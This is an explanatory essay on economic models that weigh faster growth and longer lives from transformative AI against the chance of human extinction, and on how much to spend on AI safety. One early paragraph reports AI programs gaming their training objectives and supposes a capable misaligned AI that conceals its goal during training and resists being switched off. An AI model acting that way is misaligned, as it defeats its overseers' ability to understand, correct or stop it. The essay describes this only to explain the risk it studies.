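# Expected welfare, extinction risk from transformative AI, and the size of alignment budgets

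## What is being weighed, and in what units?

Economists who study extinction risk from artificial intelligence treat it as a problem of choice under uncertainty. Advanced AI may make people much richer, but it may also, with some small probability, kill everyone. To compare the two outcomes, these economists use a common unit from welfare economics, where analysts have long weighed money against the risk of death when judging road safety, pollution rules and medical care.

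The AI in these models is transformative AI, meaning AI able to do nearly all economically valuable work without human help. The hope of very large gains rests mostly on research. Growth depends on new ideas, the number of capable researchers limits the supply of ideas, and machines that produced ideas themselves would lift that limit. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works with the example of growth rising from the 2 percent a year of recent American history to 10 percent. (Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, is the journal version of the same paper.)

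The danger comes from misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with human survival or flourishing. Developers train a system by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to score higher, but it has proved hard to write down a score that captures what they want. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives examples. One program avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever. Another, trained to reach a coin at the right end of a video-game level, kept running to the right after researchers moved the coin. A far more capable system with a wrong goal would have reason to perform well in training, conceal the goal, and resist attempts to switch it off. Jones adds that the gains and the danger are correlated, since an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten human existence.

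### Adding up welfare

In these models, a planner chooses policy to maximize expected welfare. A representative agent, a single person with average consumption, stands in for the population. That person's welfare in one year is called flow utility, written u(c), where c is consumption that year.

To get from one person-year to a whole society, the planner adds up over people and over years. Later years usually count for less. At a discount rate ρ of 2 percent, a year of life 35 years from now counts about half as much as a year of life today. If N people live at the same level of consumption in every future year, the discounted sum comes to N × u(c)/ρ, which at 2 percent is fifty times one year's welfare. Now let AI kill everyone at the outset with probability p:

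expected welfare = (1 − p) × N × u(c)/ρ

When consumption grows over time, a sum with a different u(c) for each year replaces the simple fraction, but the chance of survival still multiplies the whole sum.

The models set the utility of death at zero, so there is no term here for the world in which everybody dies. *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy* (Rosen 1988) shows that this is only a choice of where to put zero on the utility scale. Give life at consumption c the utility a(c), give death the utility M, and let s be the chance of surviving. Expected utility is then s × a(c) + (1 − s) × M. Subtracting M from the utility of both states leaves s × [a(c) − M] and doesn't change the ranking of gambles. The ranking therefore depends only on the new flow utility, u(c) = a(c) − M, which measures how much better it is to be alive than dead.

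The expected-welfare sum treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies and the certain death of one person in ten as equally bad. Jones notes that many people feel the first is worse, which would support more caution than his models show. The sum also depends on who is counted. The 2024 paper includes people born later, while the baseline in Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, includes only people alive today.

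### Curvature

An extra $1,000 means more to someone living on $10,000 a year than to someone living on $100,000. The standard formula for this is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1−θ)

where θ is the curvature of utility (economists call it the coefficient of relative risk aversion, and the 2024 paper writes it γ) and ū is a constant. One more unit of consumption adds c^(−θ) to utility. So when consumption doubles, the value of a further dollar falls to a half if θ is 1, to a quarter if θ is 2 and to an eighth if θ is 3. At exactly θ = 1 the fraction would require dividing by zero, and a logarithm takes its place: u(c) = ū + log c, or "log utility".

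You can get a feel for your own θ by imagining a coin toss. Heads doubles your consumption for good, and tails cuts it. How large a cut would you risk? Someone with log utility would accept a cut of up to a half. With θ = 2 the limit is a third, and with θ = 3 it is about a quarter.

For AI, the formula's behavior at very high consumption matters most. Under log utility, each doubling of consumption adds about 0.69, so utility grows without limit. With θ = 2, the formula becomes ū − 1/c. If today's consumption is set at 1, the first doubling adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, and all future doublings together add 1. Flow utility approaches ū but never exceeds it. Utility is bounded in this way for every θ above 1, so even an AI that delivered infinite consumption would produce only a finite gain in welfare.

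The constant ū also sets how much better life is than death. When θ is above 1, the other term in the formula is negative, so without a positive ū every life, however rich, would be worse than death. Economists can't infer the size of ū from ordinary economic decisions, such as how much to save or work, because adding a constant to utility leaves those decisions unchanged (Rosen makes this point about his own version of the constant). They have to look at choices in which people put their lives at risk.

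### What a year of life is worth

People trade money against small risks of death all the time. Suppose that each of a thousand people faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $10,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average, though none of them has put a price on their own certain death. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut.

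Much of the evidence comes from wages, since dangerous jobs have to pay more. Rosen used an earlier study in which workers earned about $4 a week extra, in 1968 dollars, for each additional 1-in-1,000 chance of being killed. Over fifty working weeks that is $200, and dividing by 1/1,000 gives $200,000, or $630,000 in 1986 dollars. He also warned that studies comparing industries rather than occupations had produced values up to five times as large. Researchers now also use surveys and purchases of products such as bicycle helmets and smoke alarms. Shulman and Thornley report that the US Department of Transportation used a main figure of $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

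The $10 million in the AI models is thus a conventional round number, and plausible values extend well above and below it. Some economists doubt that there is a single correct value. *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life* argues that looking for one is misguided, especially if the amount people would pay per unit of risk varies with the size of the risk. This objection is clearly strong when the risk is extinction.

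The next step turns the value of a life into the value of a year. Jones takes a 40-year-old with about 40 years left and divides $10 million by 40, which gives $250,000. Consumption per person in the United States is around $40,000 in his calibration, so one more year alive is worth about six years of consumption. This ratio is v, and in terms of the utility function it is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

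Dividing the welfare from a year of life by u′(c), the welfare from one more dollar, converts it into dollars. Dividing again by c, annual consumption, expresses it in years of consumption.

The figure of 6 is less certain than it looks. Jones divides by 40 without discounting the later years. Discounting them at 2 percent would turn the same $10 million into about $363,000 a year, or nine times consumption. His 2025 paper uses consumption of $56,000 and values remaining life at about 180 years' consumption, which gives a lower v of about 4.5 when divided by 40. Rosen's estimate, which used a much lower value of life and an interest rate of 8 percent, was 2.8. The "v = 6" in the models is probably best read as something between 3 and 9.

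With v in hand, ū follows. At today's consumption of 1 an extra unit of consumption adds exactly one unit of utility, whatever θ is, so flow utility today must equal v, which is 6. Under log utility, log 1 is zero and ū is 6. With θ = 2, flow utility today is ū − 1, so ū is 7. With θ = 3 it is ū − 0.5, so ū is 6.5. All three versions agree about the present and differ about everything else, as the formula shows when consumption rises:

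| Consumption (today = 1) | Flow utility, θ = 1 | Flow utility, θ = 2 | Flow utility, θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.90 | 6.50 |
| 100 | 10.61 | 6.99 | 6.50 |
| Infinite | no limit | 7.00 | 6.50 |

Under log utility, a hundredfold rise in consumption makes a year of life 77 percent better. With θ = 2, no amount of consumption can make it more than 17 percent better, and with θ = 3 the limit is 8 percent. Death removes 100 percent of the year's value in every column. Most of the disagreement about how much extinction risk to accept for the sake of growth is visible in these figures.

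The value of a year of life, v, also rises as people get richer, and it rises faster when utility is more sharply curved. If consumption doubles, v goes from 6 to only 6.7 under log utility, but to 13 with θ = 2. This is because with sharply curved utility, extra consumption adds little to a rich person's welfare compared with more time.

The formula is unreliable far below today's American consumption. Flow utility reaches zero at one-seventh of that level, about $5,700 a year, when θ = 2, and at about $11,100 when θ = 3. The model therefore implies that people who live on less would be better off dead, which is absurd as a description of the world's poor. This does little harm to the AI models' main results, which mostly concern consumption above the American average, but it shows that the calibration fixes the curve at only one point.

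### From workplace safety to extinction

Rosen traces the economics of mortality risk to the 1960s, when environmental worries and a growing medical sector created a practical need for it, and to early work by Thomas Schelling and Ezra Mishan. In his own paper, he values a reduction in risk by the years of life it makes possible, discounted to the present. The AI models apply the same idea to everyone at once.

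Richard Posner, an American judge, applied cost-benefit analysis to the end of civilisation in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). *The Big One*, Parson's long review of the book (2007), lists the four risks Posner examined: asteroid impacts, a runaway reaction in a particle accelerator, climate change and bioterrorism. Posner's numbers show how much depends on the choice of units. In a talk covered by the magazine Reason, he put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, made up of $7 million per life and a further $300 trillion for pain and suffering. Yet *Risky Business*, Slate's review of the book, gives his figure for human extinction as only $600 trillion, or under $100,000 for each of the more than six billion people then alive.

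*Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) includes the value of all future human lives in the loss from extinction, using asteroid defence as its worked example. This makes the stakes vastly larger than any sum based on what living people would pay for their own safety.

In the same year, Robert Hall and Charles Jones published a study of the value of life and the rise in health spending, and the AI papers build on it. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, in papers of 2015 and 2020, used the value of a statistical life to calculate the gains from averting catastrophes. In 2016, Jones asked what happens when new technologies bring both income and lethal risk. He argued that because life becomes more valuable as people get richer, a rich society may do best to slow its growth or steer innovation toward saving lives.

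### Two questions

Jones's two papers on AI ask different things, and public argument often runs them together.

The 2024 paper models the choice of whether to deploy the AI at all. Deploying it carries a probability p of human extinction, but if humanity survives, consumption grows much faster than it would without the AI. Without it, consumption grows at the usual rate, without that risk. The planner deploys the AI if (1 − p) times welfare with AI exceeds welfare without it. The risk cutoff p* is the highest probability of extinction at which this still holds, so the planner decides by comparing p with p*.

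In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer, which he calls a complementary question. The planner divides income between consumption and safety, and adds to safety until the last dollar's gain in the chance of survival is worth only as much as the consumption given up. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States' GDP per person of roughly $85,000. This willingness to pay is the most the planner would give up to eliminate the risk. The best budget may be far lower, because it also depends on how much risk the money removes.

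The same assumption can affect the deployment decision and the safety budget differently. A higher value of life makes the planner more cautious in both, lowering p* and raising the budget. Faster growth makes the planner more willing to deploy, because growth is the benefit of taking the risk, but it also strengthens the case for spending on safety. In the budget question, growth arrives whether or not anyone pays for safety, and a richer future is one more reason to pay for the chance to see it. Deciding to deploy does not settle the budget either. If p* were 5 percent and the actual risk 2 percent, the planner would deploy the AI, but might still find it worth a great deal of money to reduce the risk.

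## How much extinction risk would faster growth be worth?

Jones (2024) uses two models to study how much extinction risk faster growth would be worth. In one, the planner chooses how long to run the AI, and each year of running it adds some growth and some risk. In the other, the planner decides once whether to deploy the AI, and all the risk comes at deployment.

### Running the AI for a limited time

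Suppose the AI raises growth to g a year while it runs, and each year of running carries an extinction hazard h. If today's consumption is 1, then after T years consumption has risen to e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−hT). Jones simplifies by compressing all of this into one moment. The planner picks T, humanity either dies or survives, and the survivors consume e^(gT) in every year from then on. Expected welfare is

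e^(−hT) × N × u(c)/ρ, with c = e^(gT)

To find the best T, think about running the AI for one more year. The cost is a chance h of losing u(c), the welfare from a year of life. The benefit is that consumption rises by g × c, and each unit of that is worth u′(c). Both apply to every person in every future year, so population and the discount rate multiply the two sides equally and drop out. The planner should carry on while h × u(c) is smaller than g × c × u′(c). Dividing both sides by h × c × u′(c) leaves v, the value of a year of life, on the left, and gives the stopping rule:

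continue until v(c) = g/h

As the AI runs, people get richer and v rises, until a year of life is too valuable to keep risking. With growth of 10 percent and a hazard of 1 percent, g/h is 10, so the AI should run until v rises from 6 today to 10.

How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility. Under log utility, v equals 6 + log c, so v reaches 10 when log c reaches 4. That requires a 55-fold rise in consumption and 40 years of AI use. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving those 40 years is only 67 percent. Markus' Academy (2023), a summary of Jones's lecture in Princeton's online series, compares the 55-fold rise to all the growth of the last 2,000 years. With θ = 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 percent.

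| θ | Consumption when the AI stops (today = 1) | Years of use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If the hazard is 2 percent instead, g/h is 5, which is below today's v of 6, so the planner never switches the AI on. The hazard would have to be below 1.67 percent (10 percent divided by 6) for the planner to start. This threshold is the same for every curvature θ because Jones calibrates every version to the same v today, so θ affects only how long the planner runs the AI.

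Jones describes the two hazards as "completely made up", and the value of v is not much more certain. If v is 4.5, as his 2025 calibration implies, a planner with log utility would run even the AI with a 2 percent annual risk for five years, and would run the 1 percent AI for 55 years, at a total risk of 42 percent. If v is 9, the planner would run the 1 percent AI for ten years, at a total risk of just under 10 percent. At θ = 2, the total risk rises from about 1 percent to 10 percent as v falls from 9 to 3.

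Log utility also has a strange consequence when the AI is safer. With a hazard of 0.5 percent, the planner runs it for 140 years, accepts a 50 percent chance of extinction, and aims for consumption 1.2 million times today's. Each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, so the planner uses the extra safety to run the AI longer and get more doublings. With θ = 2, the planner runs the same AI for 11 years, at a total risk of about 5 percent. In a forum discussion of the paper, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, one commenter objected that humans don't function as the log result implies. That seems right, at least for consumption a million times higher than anyone has experienced.

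### Growth that would have happened anyway

In this model, growth stops when the planner stops the AI, so the planner must choose between risky growth and none. This overstates the benefit of AI, because American incomes have grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years without it.

Tom Houlden's *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (2024) relaxes this assumption. Houlden lets consumption grow at 2 percent a year once the AI is off, and spreads the extinction risk over the years of use. With θ at 1.01, close to log utility, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, the shorter run cuts the total extinction risk from about 31 percent to 14 percent.

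Two things change in the planner's sum. The AI now deserves credit only for the growth it adds, which is 8 percentage points instead of 10. Extinction also costs more, because it destroys a future that would have kept getting richer. If g₀ is growth without the AI, the stopping rule under log utility becomes

h × (v + g₀/ρ) = g − g₀

The discount rate matters again because ordinary growth takes time to pay off. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the rule gives 16 years of use, close to Houlden's figure. At 2 percent it gives 10 years, and at 1 percent the planner never starts.

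Houlden calls the overall effect of this extension pretty modest, which is true when the AI brings growth much faster than 10 percent, but not at Jones's own 10 percent. With θ = 2 and a hazard of 1 percent, Jones's planner uses the AI for 4.5 years. If ordinary growth of 2 percent is added, the planner does not use it at all for any discount rate below about 7 percent. So even the small risks in the lower rows of the table depend on the assumption that the alternative to AI is stagnation.

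### Deploying it once and for all

Jones's other model includes ordinary growth. Without the AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year forever. With it, consumption grows at 10 percent a year, but deploying it immediately kills everyone with probability p. The planner can't switch the AI off later or wait for a safer one.

The effective discount rate also depends on the birth rate b and the death rate m. The planner adds up the welfare of everyone alive, so population growth partly offsets discounting, and the effective rate is ρ − b + m. Jones sets ρ − b and m at 1 percent a year each, which makes the effective rate 2 percent.

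Write U(AI) for total discounted welfare if the AI works, and U(no AI) for welfare without it. At the risk cutoff, (1 − p*) × U(AI) equals U(no AI), which gives

p* = 1 − U(no AI)/U(AI)

The case θ = 2 and v = 6 is easy to work by hand, because flow utility is then 7 − 1/c. A constant 7 a year, discounted at 2 percent, is worth 7/0.02 = 350, which would be total welfare if everyone had infinite consumption from the start. The 1/c term reduces this, but it shrinks as consumption grows. Its discounted value is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 at 2 percent growth and 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3 at 10 percent growth. Welfare is therefore 325 without the AI and 341.7 with it. The ratio of the two is 0.951, so p* is 1 − 0.951, or 4.9 percent.

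By the same numbers, even infinite consumption would justify only a small risk, because ordinary growth already brings people close to the ceiling on utility. Over the whole future, the shortfall without AI is 25 out of 350, or 7.1 percent. By raising consumption, AI could at most remove that shortfall, so no planner with these preferences would accept more than a 7.1 percent chance of extinction for it. Growth of 10 percent alone removes two-thirds of the shortfall. Jones made the point more loosely in 2024, when he said that growth of 10 percent "would be just as good as a singularity". The quote appears in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's business school that the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) republished.

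The table gives the risk cutoff for different curvatures, with and without an improvement in mortality. The rows for 1.01, 2 and 3 come from Jones's paper, and the row for 1.5 is calculated with the same formula.

| θ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10.3% | 16.7% | 33.7% | 37.5% |
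| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The 93 percent in the top row shouldn't be taken too seriously. With θ at 1.01, utility has a ceiling, but it is almost 18 times today's level, and consumption would have to rise more than 10^27-fold for utility to reach even half that ceiling. Exact log utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing and gives it as a reason to prefer θ above 1.

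The row for θ = 1.5 matters because *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), a blogger's reworking of Jones's paper, puts measured risk aversion at around that level. Its cutoff of 10 percent is twice what Jones gets at θ = 2 but still far below the one-in-three gamble that made his paper well known. The value of life matters less here than in the model with a yearly hazard. At θ = 2, raising v from 3 to 9 lowers the cutoff for 10 percent growth from 8.7 to 3.4 percent.

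Jones's figures in the table come from the November 2023 working paper, and the later version of the model gives lower cutoffs. In slides for an October 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) summarized the journal article as finding a cutoff of "2% or less" when θ is 2 or 3. The cutoffs are probably lower because the revised model, as Houlden describes it, adds up welfare over whole lifetimes and uses separate discount rates for a person's own later years and for people born later. Those born later would be well off even without AI, so faster growth does less for them. With both rates at 1 percent, this approach gives a cutoff of about 2.2 percent at θ = 2 and 0.5 percent at θ = 3.

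One participant in the forum discussion complained that the mathematics only formalizes what could be said in words: if you don't care much about enormously wonderful futures, you won't risk much to reach them. This fairly summarizes the results on consumption, but you couldn't infer from it that growth of 10 percent captures most of the value of a singularity, or what happens when the AI also keeps people alive.

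### Trading lives for lives

An AI that can raise growth to 10 percent might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones considers an AI that halves mortality from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

The effective discount rate then falls from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. At θ = 2, the ceiling on total welfare rises from 350 to 7/0.015 = 466.7. Subtracting a shortfall of 8.7 gives welfare of 458 with the AI, while welfare without it is still 325. The cutoff is 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent, about six times the earlier figure.

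Nearly all of this comes from medicine. If the AI halved mortality and did nothing for growth, the cutoff would still be 25.8 percent. Extra consumption adds little as utility nears its ceiling, but an extra year of life adds a full year of utility. The planner can compare medicine and extinction directly because both change how many years people live. Markus' Academy describes this as trading "lives vs lives" instead of lives against consumption.

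The same thing happens in the model with a yearly hazard. Houlden supposes that the AI also makes the population grow at a rate n while it runs, and the stopping rule becomes v = g/(h − n). Population growth of half a percent cancels half of a 1 percent extinction hazard. If n is as large as h, there is never a reason to stop.

Houlden also explains why the cutoffs in the last two columns get closer together as θ rises. With sharp curvature, consumption hardly matters, and welfare is roughly proportional to discounted years of life. A person who discounts their own future at 1 percent and dies at 1 percent a year has 1/0.02 = 50 discounted years ahead. Halving the mortality rate raises this to 66.7. Since 50 is three-quarters of 66.7, such a person would accept up to a 25 percent chance of immediate death for the longer life. A lower discount rate would raise the cutoff. Jones still gives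 25 percent in his 2025 slides, so the mortality result holds in the revised model.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* draws a comparison with a patient who has advanced heart disease. The patient can have bypass surgery, which might kill them on the operating table, or go without it and face a small daily risk of death that accumulates over time. If the operation could give them many more healthy years, a substantial risk of dying during it may be worth taking. Everyone alive today is in something like the patient's position, since without some large medical advance we will all die anyway.

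### How much rests on the longer lives

Doubling life expectancy is a very large benefit to assume, but smaller improvements still matter. At θ = 2 with 10 percent growth, cutting mortality by one-quarter gives a cutoff of 17 percent, and cutting it by one-tenth gives 9.7 percent. So even a modest medical benefit can be worth as much to the planner as all the extra growth.

But the model makes it too easy to double a lifespan, because it assumes that people face the same risk of death at every age. An adult's yearly risk of dying actually doubles with roughly every eight years of age. Halving that risk at every age would give people the death rates of those eight years younger, and so add about eight years of life, far fewer than a hundred. To double lifespans, the AI would have to slow or reverse aging.

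The mortality argument still holds under more realistic assumptions about biology, but it is weaker. If life expectancy in the model rises from 100 years to 108, the cutoff at θ = 2 is about 8.5 percent. That probably understates the value of eight more years to people alive today, most of whom have much less than a century left. For someone with exactly 40 years left to live, eight more years together with the faster growth would justify a risk of just under 20 percent.

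The cutoff also depends on what medicine would achieve without this AI. The 29 percent cutoff is based on mortality staying at 1 percent forever without the AI. Suppose instead that ordinary research, perhaps helped by less dangerous AI, would also halve mortality, but later. With a delay of 50 years, the cutoff would be 20 percent. It would be 12 percent with a delay of 20 years and 4.3 percent with no delay. The AI's medical benefit is then only that the cures arrive sooner, which could save people who would otherwise die during the delay.

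The calculation also assumes that births continue at the old rate when mortality falls. The planner counts how many people are alive each year, regardless of whether they are the same people as before, so lower mortality raises welfare by making the population grow faster. If people responded to longer lives by having fewer children, so that the population grew no faster than before, the effective discount rate would stay at 2 percent and the cutoff would drop back to 4.9 percent.

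Jones addresses part of this worry by considering a world where the same number of people are born each year, each lives for a fixed span, and there is no discounting. Doubling the span there is worth up to a 50 percent risk of extinction, even though the population doesn't grow forever. The gain comes entirely from the population doubling. The mortality argument is stronger if the planner cares only about people alive today. With births set to zero, the formula describes the expected welfare of someone now living, with a personal discount rate of 1 percent, and it again gives 29 percent.

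harsimony pushes on the same weak point from the other side. If AI can transform medicine, it could presumably change birth rates too, so harsimony replaces births minus deaths with a single rate of population growth. When the AI raises that rate from 1 percent to 2 percent, the cutoff is 52 percent. The acceptable risk rises in a straight line with population growth, and at a high enough rate the planner would accept near-certain extinction. When harsimony makes welfare rise less than proportionally with population, using the same kind of curved formula that economists use for consumption, the cutoff falls to 8 percent. Another version, which uses the logarithm of population, gives 36 percent, but it sets today's population at 1, whose logarithm is zero, and so attaches no welfare to the people alive at the start.

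So the high cutoffs are most convincing as a description of the extinction risk that people now alive might accept for their own sake, if they expect the AI to extend their lives by a lot and expect nothing else to do so soon. When the cutoffs are applied to humanity's whole future, they depend on how much a planner values extra people.

### If the world without the AI is not standing still

The comparisons so far assume that without the AI, growth would continue at 2 percent and civilization would be perfectly safe. Both assumptions could be wrong, and correcting them would change the acceptable extinction risk in opposite directions.

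The dangerous AI is less worth the risk if growth would be faster without it. Other technologies, including AI systems too limited to threaten anyone, could raise growth without risking extinction. If they doubled growth to 4 percent, welfare without the dangerous AI would be 333.3 instead of 325, and the cutoff at θ = 2 would fall from 4.9 percent to 2.4 percent.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that much of the literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe. They argue that if some dangerous technology already exists, further development can reduce the total risk, because it brings protective technologies sooner and because richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. The growth rate that minimizes risk is then typically positive and may be high.

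An AI that removed existing extinction risks could raise Jones's cutoff substantially, because an extinction hazard enters the sum exactly as mortality does. Suppose that the world without AI faces a 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction, from causes such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war, and that a successful AI would remove it. At θ = 2, the cutoff for 10 percent growth almost doubles, from 4.9 percent to 9.6 percent. If the AI left the background risk unchanged, the cutoff would rise only to 5.0 percent. Existing dangers therefore justify accepting much more risk from AI only if there is reason to think that this AI would reduce them. Faster growth alone is not such a reason unless some of the new wealth goes into safety.

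## How much should be spent if transformative AI is coming anyway?

If companies will build transformative AI whatever the planner prefers, the planner can no longer turn the gamble down but can still give up some income to improve the odds. Jones writes that the question of how much to spend first struck him as "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics". He changed his mind because a whole country had given up income to reduce the risk of death during the Covid-19 pandemic.

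### What Covid suggests

Covid killed 1.3 million people in the United States, a mortality rate of roughly 0.3 percent. People cut back on economic activity to avoid catching it, and the country lost nearly 4 percent of GDP. Jones treats this lost output as what Americans "spent" to limit deaths. Many AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe over the next decade at 0.3 percent or more, so he suggests that comparable spending to reduce that risk could be worthwhile.

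By the usual value of life, Americans could have justified giving up much more than they did. In a 2020 paper, Robert Hall, Jones and Peter Klenow valued the deaths Covid threatened to cause and compared it with people's consumption. Using an early mortality estimate of 0.44 percent, they found that society would be willing to pay 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic, about seven times what the country actually lost.

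Jones is cautious about the comparison, noting that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. The two numbers are also not very comparable, because the 0.3 percent counts people who died despite the precautions, while the benefit of the lost output was the deaths that the precautions prevented, and nobody knows precisely how many there were. Spread over a decade, 4 percent of one year's GDP is only 0.4 percent a year.

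Two economists who discussed the paper raised other differences between Covid and AI. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, whose slides are dated two years before the paper, objects that Covid caused identifiable deaths and that the cost of fighting it was well defined, while the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what investing in safety would involve. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that people who stayed at home during Covid mostly protected themselves, and that a government could vaccinate its own citizens first. No country can keep the benefits of preventing human extinction to itself, so what Americans gave up for their own safety may be a poor guide to what they would give up for everyone's.

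### From a price to a budget

The $100,000 that each American would pay to remove a 1 percent risk of death is a one-time payment that protects them for the rest of their life. If the danger comes only once, sometime in the next ten or twenty years, people could pay in installments, which Jones puts at 5 to 10 percent of income a year.

Those figures apply only if the money removes the entire risk. The best budget also depends on how much risk each dollar removes, so Jones builds a small model that includes this.

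The model has a first period that lasts T years, with ten as the baseline. During these years the representative agent earns an income, spends a share s of it on safety and consumes the rest. At the end of the period the AI either kills everyone or doesn't, and survivors go on to enjoy the rest of their lives. With income equal to 1, the planner chooses s to maximize

u(1 − s) + (1 − risk) × β × V

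where V is the welfare that people can expect after the first period, and β discounts it by 1 percent a year for the wait. Spending on safety reduces the first term, since people consume less. It raises the second by reducing the risk. Since the baseline counts only people alive today, any case for spending rests on what they would pay to stay alive. Shulman and Thornley argue along the same lines that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on catastrophes without any appeal to the far future.

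At the best budget, the last dollar of safety spending costs as much welfare now as it adds later:

u′(c) = (fall in risk from one more dollar) × β × V

Jones rearranges this first-order condition into a form that is easier to fill with numbers:

s/(1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of remaining life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of remaining life is again about 180 years of consumption. Jones guesses that the elasticity is at least 0.01 and assumes the risk is 1 percent. Multiplying these three numbers gives 1.8 percent, so the planner should spend roughly that share of GDP. In slides from July 2025, Jones instead uses an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1 percent, which are also guesses not based on data, and again gets 1.8 percent.

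The elasticity also changes as spending grows, because the easiest gains come first. The full model therefore needs a formula for the risk at each level of spending. The one that Jones chose amounts to this:

risk = p × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(years of GDP spent)]

Here p is the extinction probability with no spending. The reducible share φ is the fraction of that risk that unlimited money could remove, and the effectiveness ξ is the fraction of the reducible risk removed by spending one full year's GDP. In the baseline, p is 1 percent and φ and ξ are both 0.5, so each full year of GDP halves the remaining reducible risk, and no amount of spending can bring the total risk below 0.5 percent. The first year of GDP cuts the total risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and the second cuts it to 0.625 percent. Jones lists the evidence on effectiveness among the open questions in his July 2025 slides,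 so these values are best read as placeholders.

### The 15.8 percent budget

The value of remaining life needs two adjustments before the model is ready to solve. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the danger arrives, so the figure of 180 years' consumption falls by a quarter, to 135. Discounting it for ten years at 1 percent reduces it further, to about 122. With θ = 2, the first-order condition becomes

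1/(1 − s)² = 4.23 × (1/2)^(10s)

The left side is the welfare lost by spending one more dollar on safety, which rises as people have less to consume. The right side is the benefit, which falls as less reducible risk remains. The benefit of the first dollar, 4.23, is the product of the length of the period (10), the rate at which the first spending removes reducible risk (0.69, the natural logarithm of 2), the reducible risk (0.005) and the value of remaining life (122). That dollar therefore appears to be worth more than four times its cost. The two sides are equal when s is 0.158.

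The planner should therefore spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Lashkari puts American spending on preventing climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP, and all investment in AI at about 1 percent when he discussed the paper.

Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best budget (% of GDP a year) | Risk that remains |
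|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| p = 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| p = 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| φ = 0.2 | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| φ = 0.8 | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| ξ = 0.2 | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| ξ = 0.8 | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Value of life $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Value of life $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |

Spending falls when ξ moves in either direction from 0.5. If money is less effective, the planner stops spending sooner. If it is more effective, a smaller budget removes most of the reducible risk. A longer wait lowers the share of GDP spent each year but raises the total. Over twenty years the planner spends about two years' worth of GDP, compared with 1.6 in the baseline. Counting one future generation as well raises the budget to 29.5 percent of GDP.

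Because nobody knows the right parameter values, Jones also solved the model 10 million times with random ones. He drew p uniformly from 0 to 2 percent, φ from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger arrives from 5 to 20 years. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When he let p range up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of runs with no spending fell to 13 percent.

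These results are the basis for the paper's main claim that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified under most assumptions.

### Does the budget cost more than it buys?

The baseline budget costs people about four times what its benefit is worth to them. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years of income and lowers the extinction risk by a third of a percentage point. A person's remaining life is worth 122 years of consumption, so the reduction in risk is worth 0.33 percent of that, or about 0.4 years.

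An average American consumes $56,000 a year, and 15.8 percent of that is about $8,850, or $88,500 over the decade. The value of remaining life after the two adjustments is about $6.8 million, and 0.33 percent of that is roughly $22,600.

The budget is even larger than the most that people would pay to remove all of the reducible risk. That risk is half a percent, and half a percent of 122 years of income is 0.61 years, or 6.1 percent of income a year for ten years. The planner recommends spending 15.8 percent a year, over two and a half times as much, to remove only part of the risk.

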